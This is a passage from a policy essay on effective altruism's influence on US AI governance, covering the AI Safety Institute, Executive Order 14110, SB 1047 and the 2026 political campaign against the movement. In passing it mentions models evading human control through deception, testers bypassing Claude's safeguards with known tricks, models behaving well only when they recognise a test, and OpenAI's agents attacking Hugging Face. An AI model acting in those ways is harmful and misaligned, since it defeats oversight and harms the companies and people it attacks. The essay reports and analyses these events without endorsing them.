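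A tester's beliefs could affect which tests are run. Christiano's views on AI takeover were less extreme than the label "AI doomer" suggests. In the comments on his post, he guessed that AI systems built by people would have about a 50 percent chance of taking over if nobody tried to prevent it, and a 15 percent chance given the efforts he expected. He admitted that "no effort" was hard to define. When another participant put the danger at 95 percent or more if society failed to respond effectively, Christiano replied that he had very little idea how real a problem takeover would be, and that arguments that it was the strong default had not persuaded him so far. Someone who thinks the outcome is uncertain and can be changed has an obvious reason to want models tested.

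### Bender's remark and the text of the executive order

Ashley Belanger reported Bender's remark in an April 2024 article about the appointment for the technology site Ars Technica. Bender objected to the doomer talk in Biden's order, which she saw as the underlying problem that had led to Christiano's appointment. She also thought NIST could probably have taken the work in a different direction. VentureBeat's sources made a different accusation, that Christiano's beliefs might distort the institute's science. Bender's complaint would have applied to any head of AI safety who did what the order required.

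Her account of the sequence is correct. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, almost six months before Christiano joined the institute, so his appointment cannot explain its contents. The order more plausibly led to his appointment, because NIST suddenly had to test powerful AI models and few people outside the AI companies had ever done so.

The order gave NIST about ten tasks, most due within a year. The table leaves out two general tasks, building facilities for testing AI and promoting international standards.

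| What the order required | Main concern |
|---|---|
| A version of NIST's guide to managing AI risks for generative AI | Mostly present harms |
| Secure methods of developing AI software | Cyber attacks |
| Guidance and benchmarks for testing harmful capabilities, such as in cybersecurity and biosecurity | Weapons and cyber misuse |
| Guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave | Loss of control, weapons and cyber misuse, and present harms |
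| Standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA | Weapons |
| A report on labelling and detecting AI-generated content and preventing AI-generated child abuse images | Present harms |
| Guidelines for evaluating a method of protecting personal data | Present harms |
| Tools to help agencies protect people's rights when they use AI, including against discrimination | Present harms |

None of these tasks was specifically about AI escaping human control, but the order mentioned it when defining "dual-use foundation models", for which the red-teaming guidelines were especially meant. These were large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyber attacks, or permit "the evasion of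 human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

The reporting rules relied on this definition. Companies training the largest models, initially those that used more than 10^26 computing operations, had to tell the government how the models performed in red-team tests based on NIST's guidelines. Until those guidelines existed, companies had to report any results they had on a short list of dangers, including biological weapons, attacks on software and a model's ability to copy itself. Nobody has established who wrote the clause on evading control, though RAND staff had supplied drafts for the reporting rules.

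Bender was therefore right that the order directed NIST to consider a scenario she regards as fantasy, but she made it sound like a larger part of NIST's work than it was. The order never used the word "extinction", half the tasks in the table were mainly about present harms, and the definition of red-teaming mentioned discriminatory outputs.

If "fantasy scenarios" includes biological weapons and cyber attacks, her criticism covers much more of the order, but the word "fantasy" is harder to defend. A Japanese cult killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995 without help from AI, and criminals attack computer systems every day. In 2023 it was uncertain how much a language model would add to these dangers, which was a good reason to run tests. The tests might have shown that the models added very little.

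In 2024, the clause on evading control was more speculative than the rest of the definition. It seems less speculative now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face. The attack did not show that AI could escape control permanently, but the clause covered only a model's ability to get around the people supervising it.

### What NIST and the institute did in 2024

The guide to generative AI that NIST produced under the order is a good test of Bender's complaint. NIST published a draft in late April 2024, less than two weeks after Christiano's appointment, so he can hardly have shaped it. The final version, published in July, covers twelve risks, including access to information about weapons, invented facts, loss of privacy, harmful bias and damage to the environment. AI escaping human control is not among them. NIST said it had focused on risks for which there was already evidence and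 had not considered speculative risks from more advanced future systems.

That document came from NIST as a whole. The institute, where Christiano worked, had a more limited agenda. Its first draft guidance, which NIST announced the same July, advised developers of powerful models to predict how people might misuse a model, measure whether it could give them real help, and put safeguards in place before release. The examples of harm included biological weapons and cyber attacks, but also child abuse images and sexual images of people who had not consented. The guidance concerned harm that people cause deliberately, rather than models acting against their developers' wishes, the problem Christiano had spent most of his career on.

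In August the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release, which Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) counts among Kelly's main achievements. That year it published two reports on joint testing with the UK institute, one in November on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one in December on OpenAI's o1. The testers examined both models' abilities in biology, cyber attacks, and software and AI development. o1 solved 45 percent of a set of public cybersecurity challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best of the other models tested. The testers also tried known tricks for getting around Claude's safeguards, and in most cases they got answers the model was supposed to refuse.

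These tests gave useful information about products on sale. The finding about Claude's safeguards did not depend on any theory about superintelligence, and it mattered to anyone worried about misuse. The tests of AI development were closer to Christiano's long-term concerns, because a system that can do AI research might speed up progress until people can no longer supervise it. But they measured ability and did not examine whether a model would deceive the people overseeing it. OpenAI had given the job of testing o1 for deception to Apollo Research, a private group in London.

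Part of the reason may be practical. An expert can mark a model's answer about a pathogen, but a convincing test of whether a model would deceive its supervisors is much harder to design, since the model may behave well only because it recognises the test. The institute also had little money. Senator Schumer announced no more than $10 million for it on the day of VentureBeat's report, so it made sense to start with the dangers the order named most clearly.

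None of this rules out influence by effective altruists. The movement's donors also give heavily to prevent engineered pandemics, so they would welcome an institute testing whether models could help someone make biological weapons. But defence officials would have wanted the same tests, and the order had already asked for guidance on biosecurity and cybersecurity. Showing that Christiano changed the institute's priorities would require comparing its plans from before and after he arrived, to see, for example, whether he replaced a proposed test of bias with one on AI research. No such plans appear to be public.

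Critics who care about discrimination have better grounds for complaint about the institute than about NIST. Neither of the institute's published tests measured bias, and its guidance on misuse did not cover an employer whose software unfairly rejects applicants. Work on bias continued elsewhere in NIST, so the institute's choice of subjects does not by itself show that resources were taken from that work. In November 2024 the institute also hosted the first meeting of an international network of similar bodies, which made AI-generated content one of its priorities. Governments and a foundation promised more than $11 million for research on such content, which already causes harm.

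### From head of AI safety to OpenAI's board

Kelly left in February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office. Christiano remained technical lead after the administration renamed the institute that June. Though hostile to effective altruism, the administration was evidently willing to keep someone with his history in a senior technical job. It may have valued his experience, or it may have given little attention to his past.

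By July 2026, Christiano described himself on his website as a former technical lead who was now a technical adviser. He had returned to ARC as its executive director but still worked for the government one day a week. He has not published when he gave up the more senior government role.

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, and its safety committee, while remaining a government adviser. The foundation said he would recuse himself from all government matters involving OpenAI and from all evaluations of models. The recusal deals with the most obvious conflict of interest, since he will not help the government judge a company he helps oversee. But it also prevents him from testing AI models, which the government hired him to do in 2024.

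Christiano's estimates had become more urgent by 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. His 2023 estimate of 22 percent had no deadline, so the figures are not directly comparable. He again described them as subjective beliefs that did not come from a model. He also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge AI companies by behaviour and results they can verify. Outsiders who follow that advice will want tests by people with no stake in the outcome, and Christiano's seat on the OpenAI board makes it harder for him to be one of those people.

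## The criticism from the technology industry and the Trump administration

Like Emily Bender, technology investors and the Trump administration firmly dismiss warnings that AI could cause human extinction. Bender thinks the warnings help AI companies avoid rules that would restrain them now, while the investors and officials think the warnings will produce too many rules, which would shut out new companies and let China overtake the United States. Their campaign began with essays in 2023 and a fight over a California bill in 2024. By September 2026, the Defense Department was attacking effective altruism by name.

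### Andreessen's Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, set out the argument in a June 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". He borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who had noticed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on selling alcohol. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers made money when legal sellers closed. In Andreessen's account, the Baptists of AI sincerely believe that it may destroy humanity, and the bootleggers are executives who would profit if regulation protected them from startups and open-source models, which anyone can download. He thought the bootleggers usually win, and that anyone who receives a salary or grants for spreading alarm about AI is probably one of them.

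Andreessen also said the danger was imaginary, because AI is code that people own and control and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. This resembles Bender's view that a system without understanding has no aims, and it has the same weakness, since software can do damage without being alive. He made a stronger point when he asked what evidence would show that people who believed in the danger were wrong. Few of them had a good answer in 2023, but his question is also a good reason for governments to test AI models.

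In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published that October, he listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considered hostile to progress, along with "tech ethics" and "trust and safety". Bender's field and effective altruism were therefore on the same list. He also wrote that slowing AI down would cost lives that AI could have saved, and called this a form of murder. Effective altruists count preventable deaths in much the same way. By that reckoning, a delay saves more lives than it costs if

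p × N > D

Here p is how much the delay lowers the chance that AI kills everyone, N is the number of people alive, and D is the number who die while waiting. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year through better medicine. A year's delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of AI killing all eight billion people by more than 1 in 8,000. Andreessen in effect sets p at zero, so in his view any delay causes deaths without preventing any.

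### The fight over SB 1047

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. It covered AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut the models down. The state could have sued them over mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million.

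One of the bill's sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction. The Dossier, a partisan newsletter hostile to the movement, says the center has received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. This is a clearer example of influence than the Horizon fellowships, because an organisation with effective altruist money openly sponsored a bill on catastrophic risk, and both houses of the legislature passed it.

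Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill, arguing that developers who gave their models away would be liable for what other people did with them. This was a reasonable worry, because nobody can shut down a copy of a model on someone else's computer, and Wiener changed the bill so that the shutdown rule covered only copies the developer controlled. The argument that the bill would crush small startups was weaker, since few of them can spend $100 million on training a model. Opponents also pointed out that Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sold AI safety tools and might have gained customers from the bill. He said in July 2024 that he was giving up his stake.

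Most of the biggest companies did not see the bill as protecting them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then said that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out large models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, whose strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

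### Sacks and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation in 1971. A rule that favours an industry is worth a great deal to a few companies, which lobby hard for it, while the cost to each member of the public is too small to be worth fighting. Companies can benefit even from a rule that costs them money if it hurts their rivals more. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $5 million a year. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but half for a startup with $10 million. The large company comes out ahead if having fewer competitors brings it more than $5 million a year in extra profit.

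In October 2025, David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying on X to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, about his fear of what AI was becoming. Sacks also blamed the company for a wave of state laws, which he said hurt startups. Dario Amodei answered that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and pointed to the revenue threshold in SB 53.

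The threshold is a good answer to Sacks's accusation, because it puts most of the burden on Anthropic and its largest competitors. The accusation fits licensing better, because a company that needs a licence to build a model has to satisfy officials before it has anything to sell, which is much easier for an established company. *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race*, an opinion piece by Erwin, a director of the lobby group Americans for Tax Reform, attacks Senator Blumenthal's 2023 licensing plan. Erwin says the plan would have given "the Sam Altmans of the world a cartel" and calls it the brainchild of a fellow with effective altruist funding. But Altman had recommended licences to Blumenthal's subcommittee, so the plan is better evidence of capture by OpenAI than by effective altruists.

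Amodei's September 2026 proposal that the leading companies and governments coordinate to limit the pace of AI development strengthens the accusation. Competitors who all agree to slow down keep their places in the market, and if the government enforces the limit, no newcomer can overtake them. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, made this point on Fox News. According to Mother Jones, he called the warnings a coordinated campaign to frighten people into irrational decisions that "benefit some of these incumbents". But a company that is sincerely afraid might make the same proposal. Anthropic's motives would be easier to judge from the proposal's details, such as whether the limit would reduce its sales and whether outsiders could check its compliance.

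The administration's other objection is that America would lose to China if it slowed down. This is a serious argument against the United States slowing down alone, but Amodei's essay also asked for international cooperation. Erwin goes further and compares effective altruists to people who wanted America to destroy its own nuclear weapons during the Cold War. He doesn't mention that many effective altruists support limits on selling advanced chips to China, which are meant to slow China down.

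### The $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Sacks widened his attack in November 2025. In a post described by Roytburg (2025) in the *Fortune* article *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Sacks argued that donors had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI through what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of groups concerned with existential risk. She traced much of their money to Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, and said the four had given more than $1 billion in all.

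That sum is about right. Coefficient Giving had granted $330 million by 2023, and it committed another $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Adding the roughly $150 million that Tallinn has given over the years brings the total to $999 million. The close match is partly luck, because the figures cover slightly different periods and leave out Bankman-Fried's giving and Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute. Including those would raise the total to about $1.65 billion, though the institute spent only $46 million in 2025 and may not have used much of Buterin's gift.

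Sacks called the $1 billion "propaganda money", but the donors gave that sum over about ten years, and much of it paid for technical research. A grant to a laboratory that studies why models deceive their users might eventually lead to an alarming headline, but its main product is research. His figure is also out of date, because Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The Bull Moose Project, an advocacy group that supports Trump's agenda, claims that the movement spent $5.9 billion in six years, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). That total covers left-of-centre political causes, lobbying and grants to non-profits in general, so most of it cannot have gone to AI safety.

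Sacks cited a survey as evidence that the money had changed public opinion. In it, 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with only 39 percent in the United States. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* for 2025 gives the same figures, and puts Canada at 40 percent and the Netherlands at 36, although no one has accused effective altruists of spending heavily to make the Dutch fear AI. The American figure had also risen by about four points since 2022, while the donors' spending was growing. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the donors emphasise.

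By the spring of 2026 Sacks was also trying to maintain discipline among conservatives. Staff at the Center for AI Safety had set up a campaign called Humans First, which relaunched as a conservative group led by Amy Kremer, an organiser of Trump's rally on 6 January 2021. After The Dossier published an investigation of the group's origins, Sacks called the group "a censorship power play" in a post viewed more than 21 million times. Elon Musk called the findings "troubling". Kremer told the Washington Examiner that the group had separated from the center before she joined, that it had taken no money from Moskovitz, and that she didn't know who he was.

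In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including his former strategist Steve Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking Trump to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before their release. The group's origin does not explain this support. Some of the signers may not have known its history, but Bannon and Kremer had their own reasons to distrust large technology companies, including their treatment of Trump after 2020.

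### September 2026

The campaign against effective altruism followed a week of warnings from inside the industry. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 9 September, saying that colleagues believed AI could kill everyone before the end of the decade. Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" appeared on 12 September. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, endorsed it within hours.

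Trump replied on Monday 14 September, telling Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, "The robots will not be taking over," according to Scribner (2026) in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. He called the whole thing a hoax. By the next day, the Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and Michael had told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". On 17 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy.

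At about the same time, the *New York Post* also described the movement as a "group of woke elitists" who believed in open borders, and linked it to Amodei and others who wanted a slowdown. A second story was about the sex life of Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and his relationship with a sex writer. *Mother Jones* observes that the story barely discussed his ideas about AI.

The following week a memo began to circulate in the White House. Axios reported on it on 24 September in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The memo was not an official document, as it was written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. It said that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "shrimp over families". It named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the builders of the movement's network, and called their family and professional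 ties "The Anthropic knot". It also listed views on abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds that would offend conservatives, but did not directly connect them to Dario Amodei.

Some of this hostility predated the warnings. In February Anthropic had refused to drop restrictions on using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that work without human control. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, accused the company of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to "strong arm the United States military into submission" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Forlini says the administration also had an economic motive, because it feared that a slowdown would bring down a stock market that AI companies had pushed up.

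The attacks do not seem to have reassured the public. In a *Politico* poll that Forlini cites, 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Adelstein's point that ordinary people have other worries was therefore less true by late 2026 than when he made it. But the public had also just heard that AI agents had hacked a real company, which explains the change at least as well as donors' spending does.

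### Whether official action followed

No official action against an effective altruist organisation appears to have followed by early November. Congress and the tax authorities were pursuing other non-profits. On 22 September two Republican House committee chairmen asked the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service to investigate groups campaigning against data centres. RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026) describes their target as a network around Neville Roy Singham, a businessman based in Shanghai. The groups it names are on the socialist left, and none belongs to the effective altruism movement.

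The Treasury had reportedly begun reviewing the tax status of left-leaning non-profits before the campaign started. In a letter of 2 September published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), senators objected to a reported plan to remove tax exemptions from groups including the Open Society Foundations and the Southern Poverty Law Center. Truthout's *The IRS Has Launched at Least 4 Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (2026) describes an internal memo that does not identify the groups under investigation. An effective altruist organisation could be among them, but there is no evidence that one is.

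In February Hegseth ordered his department to treat Anthropic as a risk to its supply chain. The order threatened the company's business with military contractors, and Anthropic sued. Effective altruism was part of Hegseth's justification, but the dispute was about what the military could do with Claude, so the government would have had a reason to punish Anthropic even if the company had no connection to the movement.

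### The Stanford Review's claim of coordination

The Stanford Review tried to show that the warnings of that summer were one operation. It connected the attack on Hugging Face, an open letter from 1,300 employees of AI companies, the investigation by METR and Redwood Research into the attack, Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. Some of the links it drew between the people involved are much stronger than others.

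| Link alleged by The Stanford Review | How it stands up | Kind of association |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack | Correct; the grant was $36 million | Grantee |
| Amodei and Paul Christiano lived and worked together in the 2010s | Correct; Open Philanthropy disclosed this when it made its grant to OpenAI in 2017 | Personal and professional |
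| Page Hedley, whose group Guidelight supported the letter, was a director of Longview Philanthropy, which received FTX money | The job was in 2024 and 2025, and the FTX fund had closed in 2022 | Past employment at an effective altruist organisation; no sign of a personal tie to FTX |
| Steven Adler of Guidelight worked for an institute founded by a "fellow effective altruist", Jason Crawford | Misleading; Crawford leads a separate movement devoted to progress and has written about its disagreements with effective altruism | Weak or none |
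| Two congressmen who introduced AI bills had accepted donations from Anthropic | Companies may not donate to candidates for Congress, so the money must have come from employees or a political committee | None with the movement |

*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) mentions the Redwood grant. The grant is a good reason to ask whether Redwood's report was fair, but readers can also compare the report with OpenAI's own account of the attack. The description of Adler leaves out the most relevant part of his career, his former work testing models for dangerous capabilities at OpenAI. His time at OpenAI is enough to explain why he would worry about the company's agents that attacked Hugging Face, without any influence from effective altruism.

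Some people did coordinate. Guidelight and Encode AI, a campaign group, gave the employees' letter "organizational support", but did so publicly. Coxon's resignation more strongly suggests private coordination. The Stanford Review found that his account on X was less than a week old and had no followers when he posted his resignation, yet three people, including Encode's general counsel, reposted it within 15 minutes. The general counsel and some of the others probably knew it was coming. Someone who wants the public to hear a warning would naturally tell sympathetic people and a reporter beforehand, as companies do before announcing a product.

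None of this evidence connects Coxon's publicity to the timing of Amodei's essay or the findings about the attack. A stronger case would need messages between the participants, or a grant that paid for the whole sequence. Without such evidence, the attack is a simpler explanation. It alarmed people who were already worried about AI, many of whom knew each other because they worked in the same small field. One of the two bills is also hard to reconcile with a plan to exploit the attack. The Stanford Review says Representative Jay Obernolte introduced an "amended version" of his bill, which suggests he had started on it earlier. The newspaper acknowledges that the recommendations might reduce existential risk, but still suspects the movement of hiding its real motives.

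### Replies from the movement and its critics

Singer replied in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, an essay in a Mexican newspaper. He says he first took the Pentagon's slogan for satire. The White House memo calls him a forerunner of effective altruism and its philosophical authority, which he thinks exaggerates his importance. He complains that it lists his most controversial opinions on other subjects without showing that they influenced the movement. He also says he has never been an AI doomer, and has often criticised effective altruists for paying too much attention to extinction. But he no longer regards the control of AI as a distant problem, and he fears that Trump is making it a partisan issue, as he did with climate change.

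Singer also cites a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people who identified with effective altruism. It found that 61 percent would spend the movement's resources on reducing the present suffering of people and animals, while 35 percent preferred long-term causes, which then included AI safety. This is good evidence against the memo's portrayal of the movement as obsessed with hypothetical people. But Singer admits that the movement's members have become much more concerned about AI since then.

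Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, made a similar point in November. In AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), he accepts that AI safety now gets the most emphasis but denies that "EA is AI safety", because global health has received much more money for many years. That was true in the past but may be changing. By late 2025, Moskovitz and Tuna had given more than $4 billion to all causes, with the biggest share going to global health. Their foundation expected to commit over $1 billion to AI in 2026 alone.

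Anthropic's leaders reject the label. Dario Amodei has told interviewers that he is not a member of the movement, and Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that "I don't identify with that terminology", according to Curi and Caputo. But Dario Amodei once advised Open Philanthropy and signed the Giving What We Can pledge. The memo calls him a founder of the movement, but his record supports only the weaker claim that he was close to its leaders when they began to take AI seriously.

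*The Economist* had sympathy for both sides in a leader that the Hindustan Times republished as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*. It said critics found it easier to "play the nerd than the ball", and credited effective altruists with predicting AI's rapid progress and describing dangers that later safety incidents resembled. It also worried that they trust calculations about trillions of future people, despite enormous margins of error, and lose sight of individual rights in the process. Its greatest worry was that effective altruists in Silicon Valley might gain great power by controlling AI and think that nobody else could be trusted with it. This is a better objection than the memo's because it concerns what powerful people could do rather than their opinions about shrimp, but it applies to anyone who controls such a system, including the accelerationists.

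Meanwhile, the left kept up its own attack. The New Republic accuses effective altruism of deferring to a chosen elite and helping rich people justify their wealth, and says that Musk and the investor Peter Thiel have funded parts of the movement. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir and an ally of Trump, also complains about an elite. According to Yáñez-Richards of the news agency EFE, Sankar compared the preoccupation with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, because in both a small enlightened group claims the right to restrain everyone else.

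### Money on both sides

Both sides in this dispute stand to gain or lose a great deal of money. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups that would have to comply with new rules, and a slowdown would reduce demand for the chips Nvidia sells. In November 2025 *The New York Times* reported that Sacks still held stakes in 449 companies with ties to AI while he was advising Trump on AI. He denied any conflict of interest. The people who fund AI safety also profit from AI. Stan reports that another $40 billion a year in giving depends on two AI companies' stock market listings. A long pause in AI development could reduce the wealth that funds advocacy for such a pause.

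Anthropic's position is harder to explain as a business strategy. Its warnings helped make it a target for the administration, and Curi and Caputo thought this would worry investors shortly before an expected record stock market listing. A company that wanted only to please its future shareholders might have kept quiet. Anthropic may still have calculated that its customers value a reputation for safety more than good relations with one president.

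Both sides also spend money on elections. Leading the Future, the network of super PACs backed by Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, began with more than $100 million. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Neither sum is all that its side has spent. The dispute also divides companies internally. OpenAI's president, Brockman, helps pay for the campaign against strict AI laws, while its chief executive, Altman, has endorsed Amodei's call to slow down.

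Bender and Sacks both ask who profits from fear of AI, and they point to the same donors. But an official who agreed with them that the danger was a fantasy would still not know whether to regulate AI companies. Sacks's main argument against the danger, in an August 2025 post, was that "doomers" had expected one model to improve itself and leave the rest behind, whereas the leading models had stayed close in capability. That was evidence against one scenario, but it had little bearing on whether several companies might build dangerous systems at about the same time.

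| | Bender | Sacks |
|---|---|---|
| What is false? | That language models understand anything or could have aims of their own | That one AI system will soon race ahead of all others, and that public distrust of AI arose without donors' money |
| Who gains from the fear? | AI companies, because their products look powerful and attention moves away from the harm they do | Anthropic and other established companies, because regulation would burden startups |
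| Who loses? | Workers, people subject to biased or intrusive systems, and the environment | Startups, and the United States in its competition with China |
| What should government do? | Make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and hold them responsible for their products' outputs | Regulate lightly, and replace differing state laws with one national standard |

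## The US institute under the Trump administration

The Trump administration treated effective altruism as an enemy but kept the US institute open. In 2026 the administration decided to ask AI companies for access to their most powerful models before release. Its record is a rare test of the claim that the movement shapes how governments see AI risk, because it distrusted the movement and had to decide for itself which risks to take seriously.

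### How the institute survived

Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but this did not close the institute. A memo from the government's personnel office that same day was a bigger danger. It suggested that agencies consider firing employees who were still on probation, which included nearly everyone at the institute because it was so new. A month later, there were reports that NIST was about to lose as many as 500 of its roughly 3,400 staff (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*).

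NIST did fire some people, but the firings did not reach the institute. In *On the US AI Safety Institute*, a March 2025 essay in Hyperdimensional, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued for keeping it. He wrote that its staff were mostly people worried about catastrophic risk, who seldom treat bias or misinformation as a priority. Many people in Washington believed the institute was trying to make AI "woke", he wrote, but he knew of nothing it had published that he would call woke. His description of the staff supports only a loose version of the staffing claim, because people can worry about catastrophe without belonging to the movement.

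Ball also thought it lazy to dismiss the risks as science fiction. OpenAI had just reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. He argued that anyone who called this fiction was implying that the company was mistaken or lying, and should explain why. Bender's explanation is that companies gain from making their products look powerful, but that is a good reason for a government body with nothing to sell to test the models itself.

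### Which risks the institute kept

The institute's work first changed in early March 2025, when NIST sent the institute's outside partners a new research agreement. The agreement no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness", according to *যুক্তরাষ্ট্রে এআই মডেল থেকে ‘আদর্শিক পক্ষপাত’ দূর করার নির্দেশ বিজ্ঞানীদের*, a report in the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika. The previous version had encouraged research into models that discriminate by sex, race, age or wealth, but in the new one NIST asked researchers to reduce "ideological bias" instead. Stella Biderman, who runs the non-profit research group EleutherAI, said the changes came directly from the White House, and thought the institute had needed to rewrite its plans to survive.

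In late May officials still planned to keep the word "safety" in the institute's name, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). On 3 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced a different name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", although the institute had no power to censor or regulate anyone. The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) said CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

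| Subject | In Biden's order or the earlier research agreement | In the 2025 agreement or mission |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber attacks | Yes | Kept |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Kept |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Not named |
| Models that evade human control | Yes, in the definition of the most powerful models | Not named |
| Discrimination by AI systems | Yes | Dropped |
| Labelling and tracing AI-generated content | Yes | Dropped |
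| "Ideological bias" | No | Added |
| Back doors and foreign influence in rivals' AI systems | Not among NIST's tasks | Added |
| Resisting foreign regulation of American technology | No | Added |

The words "such as" show that the mission's list of risks is not exhaustive, so the omission of nuclear weapons may mean little. The three examples are all potential catastrophes, although "demonstrable" seems meant to rule out speculation. The mission therefore dropped most of the present harms and kept the dangers that effective altruists fund people to study, except loss of control.

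Commentators disagreed about how much the institute had changed. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* called the institute's main role "more or less the same". In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the survival of its core mission on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation. That organisation's co-founder had once started an effective altruism group. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. The table supports both readings. The institute continued to test for dangerous capabilities, but its duties to the public shrank and its duties to industry grew.

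Fear of extinction is a poor explanation for the cuts to work on discrimination, because the administration that made them was hostile to effective altruism and said its concern was ideological bias. An earlier episode fits the distraction claim better. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025), Oduro, a policy manager at the research group Data & Society, recalls the institute's first public workshop, in November 2023. NIST had proposed a working group on society and technology, and Oduro asked for every group to consider discrimination. NIST instead turned the society group into one on safety and security. This is one participant's account, and it does not establish who wanted the change.

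The institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" wherever the law allowed. Researchers normally use "super intelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people. The order applies it to everything the law already calls AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The institute's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, opens with the 2025 mission almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

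### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had done research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct the institute, but he was removed after four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes the department as saying that it had decided to "move in a different direction" and thanking him for being willing to serve. The Washington Post, cited by MeriTalk, reported that he was removed because the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards the company.

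None of these accounts mentions effective altruism. Hegseth had used the movement's name against Anthropic two months earlier, so some officials may have seen little difference between the two. But Christiano, whose ties to the movement were far better documented, kept working for the institute. Burns's last employer explains that difference better than his philosophy does, although a director is also more visible than a technical adviser.

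It was reasonable to worry about Burns's past, because the institute tests Anthropic's models alongside those of its competitors, and a director who had just left the company might favour it. Governments usually deal with such conflicts by having the official sell any shares and stay out of decisions about the former employer. There are no reports that the White House considered these steps.

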